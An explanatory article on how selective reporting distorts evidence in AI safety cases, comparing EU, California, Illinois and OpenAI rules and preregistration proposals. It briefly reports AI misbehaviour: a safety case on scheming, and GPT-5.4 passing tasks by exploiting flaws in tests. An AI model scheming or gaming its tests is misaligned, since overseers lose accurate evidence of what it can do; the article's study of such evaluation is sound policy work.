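# Publication and selection requirements for evidence in AI safety cases and regulatory reviews

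## How evidence reaches a safety case or a regulator, and how selection changes what it shows

Publication and selection requirements are rules about which test results people may use to judge whether an AI system is safe. AI companies, outside auditors and government institutes test these systems constantly, but only some of their findings reach the executives and officials who decide what to release, restrict or penalise. Often the company that wants to release the system chooses which findings they see. A publication requirement lets decision-makers rely on a result only if it is public. A selection requirement lets them rely on results only if they come from a procedure stated publicly, normally before anyone knew how the tests would turn out.

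### Safety cases

A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries in which failures kill people. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to aerospace, cars and healthcare. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways must approve a safety case before they grant a licence (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*).

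The same paper sketches a safety case for an imaginary AI model. The scope defines the system and when the argument holds. In this example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and a second AI monitors for misuse. The scope also allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

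*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. The top claim in the sketch is that the model's chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. Arguments link that claim to narrower claims that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities and so could not cause such an event even if it tried. The supporting evidence includes evaluation reports, a report from outsiders who attacked the system, expert consultations and forecasts. The burden of proof is on the developer, since the system is considered unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

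Normally the developer writes the safety case, and so is the first to choose the evidence for it. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines the case, and a board or a regulator decides. The result can be what safety engineers have long called "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its authors already believed and rubber-stamps the system. Such a document has no obvious place for counter-evidence, meaning evidence that tends to show a safety claim is false.

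No complete safety case exists yet for frontier AI systems, the most capable ones. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as a goal the company is working towards. Developers have so far produced only partial cases. For example, Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

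### Evaluations, audits and regulatory review

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case consists of evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. The term covers the set-up and scoring as well as the result. Scoring usually gets less scrutiny than it should. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software wrapped around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent finding.

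An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish two activities that an audit may combine. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power was used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises something, and they apply the term to companies as well as models. They also argue that a proper audit needs deep access to non-public information. Most outside assessment of AI today lacks that access and relies on public documents and products.

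In a regulatory review, an official body examines evidence before or after it permits, restricts or penalises something. The European Commission has been able to do this for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Office's powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but is in a weaker position. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) notes that the Institute is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it sees a model before release.

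A regulator with the legal power to demand documents may still not know which ones to ask for. Martino Lena complains that under the European regime, companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. An official can hardly challenge a choice that looks like a technical detail.

### Public results and selected results

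Suppose a company runs forty evaluations of a new model, publishes the ten most reassuring in full, with data and code, and withholds the rest. The ten would satisfy a publication requirement but fail a selection requirement, because the company chose them based on their results.

Suppose a company announces that it will run the same twelve evaluations on the final version of every model and give all twelve results to a regulator. Some of the evaluations concern biological weapons, so the results stay confidential. The company meets a selection requirement but not a publication requirement.

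Publication lets outsiders check the method and find mistakes, including honest ones. A fixed procedure stops the developer from choosing evidence by its results. If publication is the only requirement, whoever controls publication controls which evidence counts, so a developer can keep a result it dislikes out of the decision by not publishing it.

Selective reporting is reporting some results and withholding others because of what they show. It is one cause of publication bias, the distortion of the public record that arises when the chance of publication depends on the result. Publication bias can also arise without bad faith, for example if journals prefer striking findings and researchers never get round to writing up the dull ones. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) uses the traditional name "file drawer" for the missing negative and null results, and describes preregistration and trial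 registries as attempts to deal with the problem.

Preregistration means recording a study's question, method and analysis, with a date, before its results are known. For example, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a trial of how AI advice affects doctors' decisions, fixed its hypotheses, design and analysis before collecting data from 259 clinicians. The stated reason was to let readers see which outcomes and analyses the researchers chose before looking at the data. Preregistration does not force anyone to publish the result, but the dated record lets readers notice when a planned result is missing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* observes that the practice barely exists in AI safety evaluation.

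### The four points of selection

Between a question about a system and a decision about it, results can drop out at four points.

**Which tests are run.** Selection begins before there are any results to withhold, because the developer chooses which dangers to look for, which version of the model to test and how to score the answers. It can test the model before adding safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone got round them, or afterwards, which shows whether they work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticises most AI companies for reporting only one of the two. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company skipped the other test or withheld the result.

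Some choices make a developer's model look more dangerous. According to Martino Lena, when OpenAI tested the capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, it counted a refusal to do a dangerous task as a success, on the assumption that the model was able to do the task but unwilling. This tends to overstate the danger, whereas counting refusals as failures would have made the same answers look safer.

**Which tests are finished.** A team may stop a test as soon as the results look good, or abandon it as faulty when they look bad. Some abandoned tests really are faulty, but people look harder for faults in results they dislike. Abandoned tests also seldom produce a report that anyone could later request.

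Which results are reported depends a good deal on contracts. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, and that readers of public material usually cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives the terms for OpenAI's GPT-5. Outsiders who tested the model before release worked under non-disclosure agreements and needed approval to publish. OpenAI summarized their key findings itself and let them check the summary for factual errors before it was published. METR, a non-profit evaluator, still published its full report, and anyone who tested the released model independently could publish without approval.

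Decision-makers also select which results to rely on. A board may read the summary and skip the appendix, and an official may set aside a result as too odd to matter. Even published evidence may have had little to do with the decision. A team of six spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case on scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the team could not establish whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research.

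A rule that closes one of these gaps can leave the others open. A requirement to disclose every result does not cover tests that the developer never ran. Preregistration covers more of the process because the plan lists tests before they start, but the developer still writes the plan, and registering it does not ensure that a board reads the results.

### What selection does to a result

The team that reviewed DeepMind's case asked whether each body of evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio quantifies this comparison by dividing the probability of a result if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the result is not evidence either way. Multiplying the odds that the claim was true before the result by the ratio gives the odds after it.

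In a hypothetical example, a safe system passes a test with probability 0.9, a dangerous one passes with probability 0.3, and the reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is safe.

Suppose first that the developer preregisters one test, runs it and reports a pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the reader's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%.

Suppose the developer runs five independent variants of the test, with the same pass rates, and reports a single pass if it gets any. A reader who knows this learns only that the system passed at least one of the five. The probability of that is 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999 for a safe system and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 for a dangerous one. The ratio is about 1.2, so the reader's belief that the system is safe rises only to about 55%. With ten variants, the ratio would be 1.03 and the belief 51%. The reported pass would then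 be practically worthless as evidence, because a dangerous system would almost always pass at least one variant.

Finally, suppose the developer discloses all five results, and only one is a pass. A safe system gives exactly one pass in five with probability 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045, and a dangerous one with probability 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.360. The ratio is about 0.00125, so belief in safety falls to about 0.1%. The pass was reassuring on its own, but under these assumptions, the five results together are very strong evidence of danger.

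| What the reader learns | Probability if safe | Probability if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One preregistered test, a pass | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| Five run, a single pass reported | 0.99999 | 0.832 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Five disclosed, one pass | 0.00045 | 0.360 | 0.00125 | 0.1% |
| Five disclosed, three passes | 0.073 | 0.132 | 0.55 | 36% |
| Five disclosed, four passes | 0.328 | 0.028 | 11.6 | 92% |
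| Five disclosed, five passes | 0.590 | 0.0024 | 243 | 99.6% |

The lower rows matter for the developer's incentives. A safe system passes at least four of the five tests more than nine times in ten, and full disclosure would then raise the reader's probability that the system is safe to 92% or higher. If the developer reports only a single pass, a reader who knows about the selection will put that probability at 55%. So an honest developer with a safe product is worse off reporting selectively, provided that readers know about it. Readers who don't know will assume the pass was preregistered and put the probability at 75%, whether or not the system is safe.

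A developer who retests until something passes, up to five times, and reports only the last run produces exactly the same ratio of 1.2 as one who hides failures. This is selection at the second point, and it may feel like ordinary debugging to the people doing it.

The figure of 1.2 also depends on what the reader assumes about the reporting rule. If the developer was free to report every pass but reported only one, a sceptic may suspect that there was only one pass, in which case the third row of the table applies.

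The independence assumption most needs correction. Real variants share a model, and often the same questions and scoring code, so they tend to pass or fail together. This correlation weakens the effect of selection. If all five variants always gave the same result, reporting only one would hide nothing and the ratio would return to 3. If, as a rough middle case, the variants are perfectly correlated half the time and independent the other half, the ratio for a single reported pass is about 1.7 and the belief about 63%. Correlation also weakens the evidence from full disclosure, since five passes in that middle case justify a belief of 83% rather than 99.6%.

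Something close to the five-variant story has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on visitors' votes for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. The paper reports 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking. The Arena measures how much people like a model's answers, not whether the model is safe, but picking the best of many scores has the same statistical effect on a safety test.

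### Three positions

One view is that safety claims and regulatory decisions should rest only on results selected through a published procedure. Another is that the decision-maker should consider all relevant results, however they came to light, and weigh each by its quality. The third is that the developer should give a reviewer every relevant result, favourable or not, but should not have to make them public.

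## What current AI laws and developer policies require of safety evidence

Lawmakers have not clearly chosen among the three positions. The European Union's Code of Practice, California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators all discuss safety evidence at some length, but none requires a published selection procedure before decision-makers can rely on a result, and none limits them to public results.

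These laws and policies differ in who chooses the tests, whether the developer must hand over unfavourable results, and who gets to see them. The European rules are close to the third position, since the regulator gets a nearly complete file and the public gets a summary. California relies on publication, mostly of summaries. Illinois has much the same rules as California but adds an auditor. OpenAI's guidance covers the quality of each reported result and barely addresses unreported ones.

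### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties in its Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission explains that this chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a signatory has complied with the Act.

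A signatory must assess four dangers whether or not it thinks its model poses them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other dangers. The signatory chooses the tests, subject to the standards in Appendix 3. Evaluations need internal validity (the result reflects what the test was meant to measure), external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility (someone repeating the test would get the same result). Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse it would. They should also have enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days.

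In the appendix, Samwald and colleagues require companies to give testers engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Testers therefore look for faults in reassuring results, which counters the habit of looking for them mainly in unwelcome ones.

Before releasing a model, the company writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and the effort made to draw out the model's abilities. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Most companies now report only one of the two.

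The duty covers unfavourable results, so a company that ran five versions of a test and submitted only the one that passed would be breaking its commitment. The word "relevant" weakens the duty, because the company is the first to decide what is relevant. The duty also does little about abandoned tests. The Code partly remedies this by requiring companies to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the Office on request. This only partly answers Martino Lena's complaint about undisclosed testing choices, because the Office has to ask and the company has to have regarded the choice as a key decision.

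The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are harder to cherry-pick than chosen examples, but five will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, five independent samples have about a 5% chance of including one (1 − 0.99⁵). If it does so 10% of the time, the chance is 41%. A 95% chance of seeing the 1% behaviour at least once would require 299 samples. The Office can ask for more samples, and would have to if it wanted to check for rare behaviour. Five might still be enough to show that the scoring is odd or that the model kept refusing.

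The Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. A company can send the report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The interim report must give the company's detailed reasons for going ahead but need not contain the evaluation results, so a model can be on sale for up to three weeks before the Office sees those results.

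The public sees much less, because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires companies to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. The decision to release a model can therefore rest entirely on unpublished evidence. The company makes this decision using its own acceptance criteria and does not have to wait for the Office's approval.

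Appendix 3.5 requires independent outsiders to test the model as well. The company picks them and justifies its choice by their expertise, security arrangements and willingness to protect confidential information. If it searches early and still cannot find anyone qualified, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. The Model Report includes the outsiders' own reports, as far as confidentiality allows.

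Stronger protections apply once the model is on the market. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access and publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they cannot normally delay publication beyond 30 business days after learning of a finding. No such limit applies to delays in publishing findings from pre-release testing, although those are the findings that could affect the release.

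A company can skip external evaluation and the public summary if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on all the relevant lightweight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. Requiring all the benchmarks is sensible because adding more makes the exemption harder to get, unlike in the five-variant example, where extra tests made a reported pass easier to get. The company still decides which benchmarks are relevant, but it must justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report, so the Office can at least object.

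### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

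Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, assesses its models against them, uses outside assessors and reviews the results before deployment. But the developer writes the framework itself, and the law prescribes no particular test or number of tests. A framework that promised "appropriate" evaluations without naming any would apparently satisfy the law, as long as it described the company's approach.

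California requires large developers releasing a new model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. A damning result from one of these assessments should appear in some form, but the developer has a lot of room to choose what to emphasize. Unlike Europe, California does not require developers to give anyone all relevant results. The summaries need not include tests outside the framework.

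The main safeguard against a selective summary is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Leaving out a bad result could make a summary misleading, and a developer that left one out deliberately would struggle to use the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But someone would first have to discover the omission. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

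State officials receive confidential summaries of risk assessments covering the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months, and these are exempt from public records requests. For a model on general release, officials do not automatically receive more than the public does, and the main evidence is whatever the developer has published. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU AI Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators.

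This arrangement lets journalists, rivals and academics look for mistakes in the published material, which the European one mostly does not, but it gives them little to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this criticism, citing a report on frontier AI policy that California's governor commissioned. The governor's experts warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even though evidence was available. The advocacy group argues that without outside verification, officials may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

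In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, probably treats safety evidence much as California's law does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats California, New York and Illinois as sharing one template, with closely matching definitions, thresholds and structure. Cooley (2026), another law firm, reports that neither New York nor California requires independent audits of compliance.

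### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a step that California had dropped. It also has nearly the same framework, summaries and ban on misleading statements as SB 53. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

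The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as is normal in financial auditing, where this arrangement has well-known problems. The law addresses the most obvious ones: neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must also be competent in frontier AI safety. No rule stops a developer from replacing an auditor it finds too thorough with one who seems more lenient.

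Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can restrict note-taking and require auditors to read the material on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those officials may request access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too. Under the audit provisions, the auditor therefore sees more than the state does, which is almost the reverse of the European arrangement.

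The auditor must determine whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency section, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor must also list material deviations and assess internal controls. The audit does not cover whether the model is safe or whether the framework called for the right tests, so a developer that followed a framework with few requirements would get a clean report.

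The audit still makes some kinds of selective reporting riskier. Suppose a framework commits a developer to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the developer drops the test after a bad preliminary result without disclosing it. An outsider reading the transparency report might not notice, but an auditor comparing the framework with internal records probably would, and would have to report the deviation if it was material. The redacted report must also describe the audit's method and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, which gives readers some idea of how thorough the audit was.

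### Federal proposals and voluntary schemes

The United States has no federal equivalent of these state laws. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but PPC Land describes the review as voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Voluntary review has its own selection problem, because a developer that expects a bad outcome can decline to take part.

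A bill in Congress would go further than Illinois. Introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), it would require independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A federal official would license "independent verification organisations", and each very large developer would have to retain one for continuing assessment (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

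These organisations would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which is a much harder job than the Illinois auditor's. To judge adequacy, they would need to know about tests the framework left out, so they would have a reason to ask for them. Licensing would also give the government some control over who judges, though the developer would still hire the organisation.

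### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

Developers' policies can go into technical detail that statutes avoid. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for example, OpenAI wants a report to state which of three claims its test supports: that a model has some ability, that its safeguards withstand attack, or that one model outperforms another. The report should then describe the exact system, the budget and the "harness", which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and further attempts.

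These choices can change a result substantially. In a cyberattack evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A developer that wanted a reassuring number could stop at 10 million. OpenAI recommends presenting such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. This would help a reader who had only the low-budget result, and a developer could do it without admitting a bad motive.

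The guidance also deals well with faults found after a test. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The correction seems reasonable, but it was large, and people made it after seeing the results. OpenAI recommends reporting which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. A strict selection requirement would also have required METR to state its disqualification rule in advance, which is difficult when nobody knows yet how the model will exploit the tests.

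The post says little about selection. It does not recommend preregistration, a list of planned tests or a duty to report every test that evaluators ran. It does recommend that reports state the number of attempts and retries, but as part of the budget allowed to the model. An evaluator could follow this recommendation fully while running five versions of the whole test and reporting only one.

OpenAI also influences outside tests of its models. It advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from the models, and asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. Both requests are sensible, since a weak set-up understates danger. In one test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious queries. The AI Security Institute still found a single method of attack that worked on all of them. If the safeguards had held, readers would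 have wanted to know how OpenAI chose the queries.

### The four texts compared

| Text | Who chooses the tests? | Must the developer hand over unfavourable results? | Who sees them? | May a decision rest on unpublished results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, within required risk areas and standards of rigour | Yes, all that are relevant to systemic risk | AI Office in full, public in summary | Yes |
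| California SB 53 | Developer, under its own published framework | In summary, for assessments under the framework | Public, with redactions | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, under its own published framework | In summary, and to the auditor where reasonably necessary | Public with redactions, auditor without | Yes |
| OpenAI's evaluation guidance | Outside evaluator, with advice and sometimes material from OpenAI | No rule | Readers of the evaluator's report | No rule |

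The company that ran forty evaluations and published the ten most reassuring would face different requirements under each. If it had signed the European Code, it would have to give the AI Office every relevant result from the other thirty, though the public might never learn that they existed. In California, its summary would have to cover the results of any of the thirty that belonged to assessments under its framework. It could probably leave out the rest unless that made its statements about risk misleading. In Illinois, an auditor might come across the thirty and would report any material departure from the framework. Under OpenAI's guidance, the ten published reports would clearly describe their harnesses and budgets but would not mention the other thirty evaluations.

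### Commitments made before the results

Some of these rules require developers to commit in advance. Signatories of the European Code must define measurable risk tiers and explain how they will use them to decide whether a model is acceptable. This limits one kind of cheating, in which a company sees a score and then sets a threshold just above it. But the company must settle this framework only by four weeks after it notifies the Commission about the model or two weeks before the model goes on the market, whichever comes first. Neither deadline depends on when testing starts, so a company could meet both and still have seen early results when it set its tiers.

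The American frameworks have a similar gap. A developer in California or Illinois can change its thresholds after a disappointing test if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The developer then writes the justification already knowing the result. A public explanation is still better than none, and thresholds do sometimes need to change, for example when a test turns out to be broken.

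OpenAI comes close to a rule for selecting results in its advice on comparing models. It recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and using either one shared harness or a standard set "chosen up front". That stops an evaluator from trying several harnesses on each model and keeping whichever gives the preferred ranking. The advice applies only to comparisons and does not include publishing the choice before the test. The European rules require published selection criteria, but these govern who gets access to a released model, not which results count.

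A developer could close most of these gaps itself by committing in its published framework, for example, to run twelve named evaluations on the final version of every model and report all twelve results. California and Illinois law would then require it to keep that commitment, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would check each year whether it had. However, a specific commitment carries more legal risk than a vague one, because both states can impose civil penalties on a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing one that is hard to break.

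## The case for relying only on results chosen by a published procedure

California and Illinois would hold a developer to a specific testing plan if it wrote one, but they give it little reason to do so. Under a selection requirement, boards and regulators would count a reassuring result only if it came from a plan published in advance, so a developer that wanted approval would have to publish one.

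### The argument

The party seeking approval usually decides which tests exist. Commercial developers have a strong incentive to make their systems look good, and in *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues list several ways to do it. Without making a false statement, a developer can report only the benchmarks on which its system does well, test the system on its own training data, publish only favourable comparisons or pick the most flattering metric. Carro and colleagues also complain that recent system cards, the reports that companies publish with their models, contain very little about why the company chose its benchmarks or whether it tried others.

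Readers cannot correct for results they do not know about. In the earlier five-variant example, a reader who knew about the hidden runs could discount the reported pass, but one who does not know whether there were four hidden runs, forty or none has to guess, and that guess may affect their conclusion more than the reported result does. Publishing the data and code does not solve this. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that open code lets others repeat the final experiment but does not reveal the versions the researchers tried and dropped. Reviewers would have to test the alternatives themselves, which those working to deadlines mostly do not do.

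Readers can better judge what a passed test means if the developer committed to that test before seeing any results. The dangerous system in the example had a 30% chance of passing one test named in advance, but an 83% chance of passing at least one of five. If the developer named the test first, readers know that the 30% figure applies. This works whatever the developer's motives, which is useful because readers cannot observe them.

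Developers need a reason to commit to a published plan, because doing so means giving up extra tries at a test. Extra tries raise even a safe system's chance of a reportable pass from 90% to almost 100%, so as long as readers take a pass at face value, any developer has a better chance of approval without a commitment. If readers give unregistered passes no weight, a developer without a plan has no passes that count. Registering one test then gives a safe system a 90% chance of approval and a dangerous one a 30% chance.

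This last step is the most controversial, because the earlier ones justify being suspicious of an unregistered result but not refusing to consider it. The best argument for refusing is practical. An official who may discount a result has to decide by how much, and then defend that decision against a developer that knows far more about its own tests. A fixed rule avoids that dispute and lets developers know in advance what they have to do.

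The argument applies only to reassuring results. A developer has no motive to run five tests in search of a failure, so a regulator has no reason here to ignore an unregistered result showing that the developer's system is dangerous. A rival company might have such a motive, and regulators could reasonably ask it for a plan too.

### A procedure in six phases

Carro and colleagues believe that PREP-Eval is the first comprehensive, step-by-step protocol for evaluating AI systems. Two of its ten authors work at the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. A company might want to use the protocol to show that its safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks.

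In the first phase, the company writes down why it is testing and what would count as success, for instance that the model helps with fewer than 1% of malicious requests. It also decides how precise the estimate needs to be. In the second phase, it surveys the available methods, picks one, gives a better reason for the choice than the method's popularity, and specifies the analysis. If it chooses red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, the protocol calls for it to estimate the risk rather than list as many problems as possible.

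In the third phase, the company circulates a plan, revises it and then registers it in a repository that records the date. It can make the plan public or, if the details would help an attacker, show it only to a review board or another trusted party. The company runs any pilots and collects the data in the fourth phase, and analyses the data in the fifth. In the sixth, it writes a final report that explains every departure from the plan, and files the report with the original plan.

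A company could still run the test first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because outsiders may ask for changes to the plan, and a company that had already finished the test would have to start again to make them. Private registration is easier to abuse. A company could file five plans, run them all and reveal only the one that went well. To prevent this, a selection requirement would need the repository to show how many plans each company had filed, or the regulator to hold the plans itself. It would also need to make companies report outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that preregistration without disclosure of outcomes gives only weak protection against selective reporting.

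PREP-Eval is fairly lenient about analysis. Phase five begins with an exploratory look at the data, after which the team may revise its analysis plan if it documents the change. This helps catch mistakes, but the team has already seen the results by then. A stricter rule would let the team add a new analysis but still require the original one.

There is little evidence yet about how the protocol works under commercial pressure. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with five reconstructions of existing studies and one hypothetical case.

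### What a plan has to fix

A promise to "test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks" leaves almost every detail of the test undecided. Vaccaro lists about thirty choices that researchers can adjust until they get the result they want. The list was written for behavioural experiments, such as studies of how AI agents negotiate or respond to moral dilemmas, but most of the choices also arise in safety testing. The table applies some of them to a safety test.

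| Choice | How it could make a system look safer | What the plan should state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Report an earlier version after the final one does worse | Exact version |
| Budget | Stop before the model has enough tokens or time to succeed | Limits on tokens, turns and time |
| Tools and memory | Withhold a tool that the model needs for the task | Full configuration |
| Prompts | Reword the request until the model refuses or fails | Exact text |
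| Refusals and faulty answers | Retry, drop or count them, whichever gives the better score | One rule for each case |
| Scoring | Change the criteria after reading the answers | Criteria, and the version of any AI grader |
| Number of runs | Stop when the average looks good | A fixed number or a stopping rule |

These choices can reverse a finding. Vaccaro combined nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers to create 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull people's later estimates towards it. Some versions showed no anchoring, some showed the reverse, and some showed a stronger effect than people typically do. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed, each from a different family, and presented their agreement as proof of robustness. Part of the spread probably reflects real differences between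 models. Each version also used only one of five questions, and averaging over all five would probably have narrowed the range.

Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models, prompts and settings in a single plan, with a rule for combining the results. One possible rule is to report the worst case, which seems right for a safety claim.

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because expense used to limit how many versions people tried and something has to replace that limit. Horton and colleagues (2023), economists whom Vaccaro quotes, could not see the benefit of preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro's argument seems right for automated tests. Preregistration matters less for a trial that needs hundreds of participants or weeks of experts' time, since few companies would pay to run five such trials and report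 only one.

Vaccaro's template also requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering. Readers should know if researchers tried fifteen prompts first, even though doing so is not misconduct. Researchers can lie on the form, but a false answer from a large developer in California or Illinois might break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, while omitting the pilots might not.

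### Proposals that stop short of exclusion

None of these proposals would stop a regulator from relying on unregistered evidence. Carro and colleagues call registration at the start and end of an evaluation a "desirable minimum", and they leave open how to use the results to decide whether to release a model. They cite several other groups that recommend preregistration, but say those groups give few details about how to do it.

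Vaccaro urges conferences and journals to encourage or require preregistration, and funders to consider requiring it. Researchers could still publish unregistered work, but reviewers should expect a full account of the versions tried and treat the results as exploratory. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, think a mandate for AI research is viable if publishing venues and reviewers agree to it. Such a mandate would determine what journals and conferences publish, but a regulator could still read work that they did not publish.

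*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a sliding scale for randomised trials that compare people who have access to an AI system with people who don't. At the lowest level, researchers only state which open-science practices they followed. At higher levels, they share their materials, an independent party verifies that the registration was complete and preceded the data, and others repeat the work. The strength of a claim should rise with the level reached. The paper mentions mandatory preregistration only as something institutions might adopt as the field matures.

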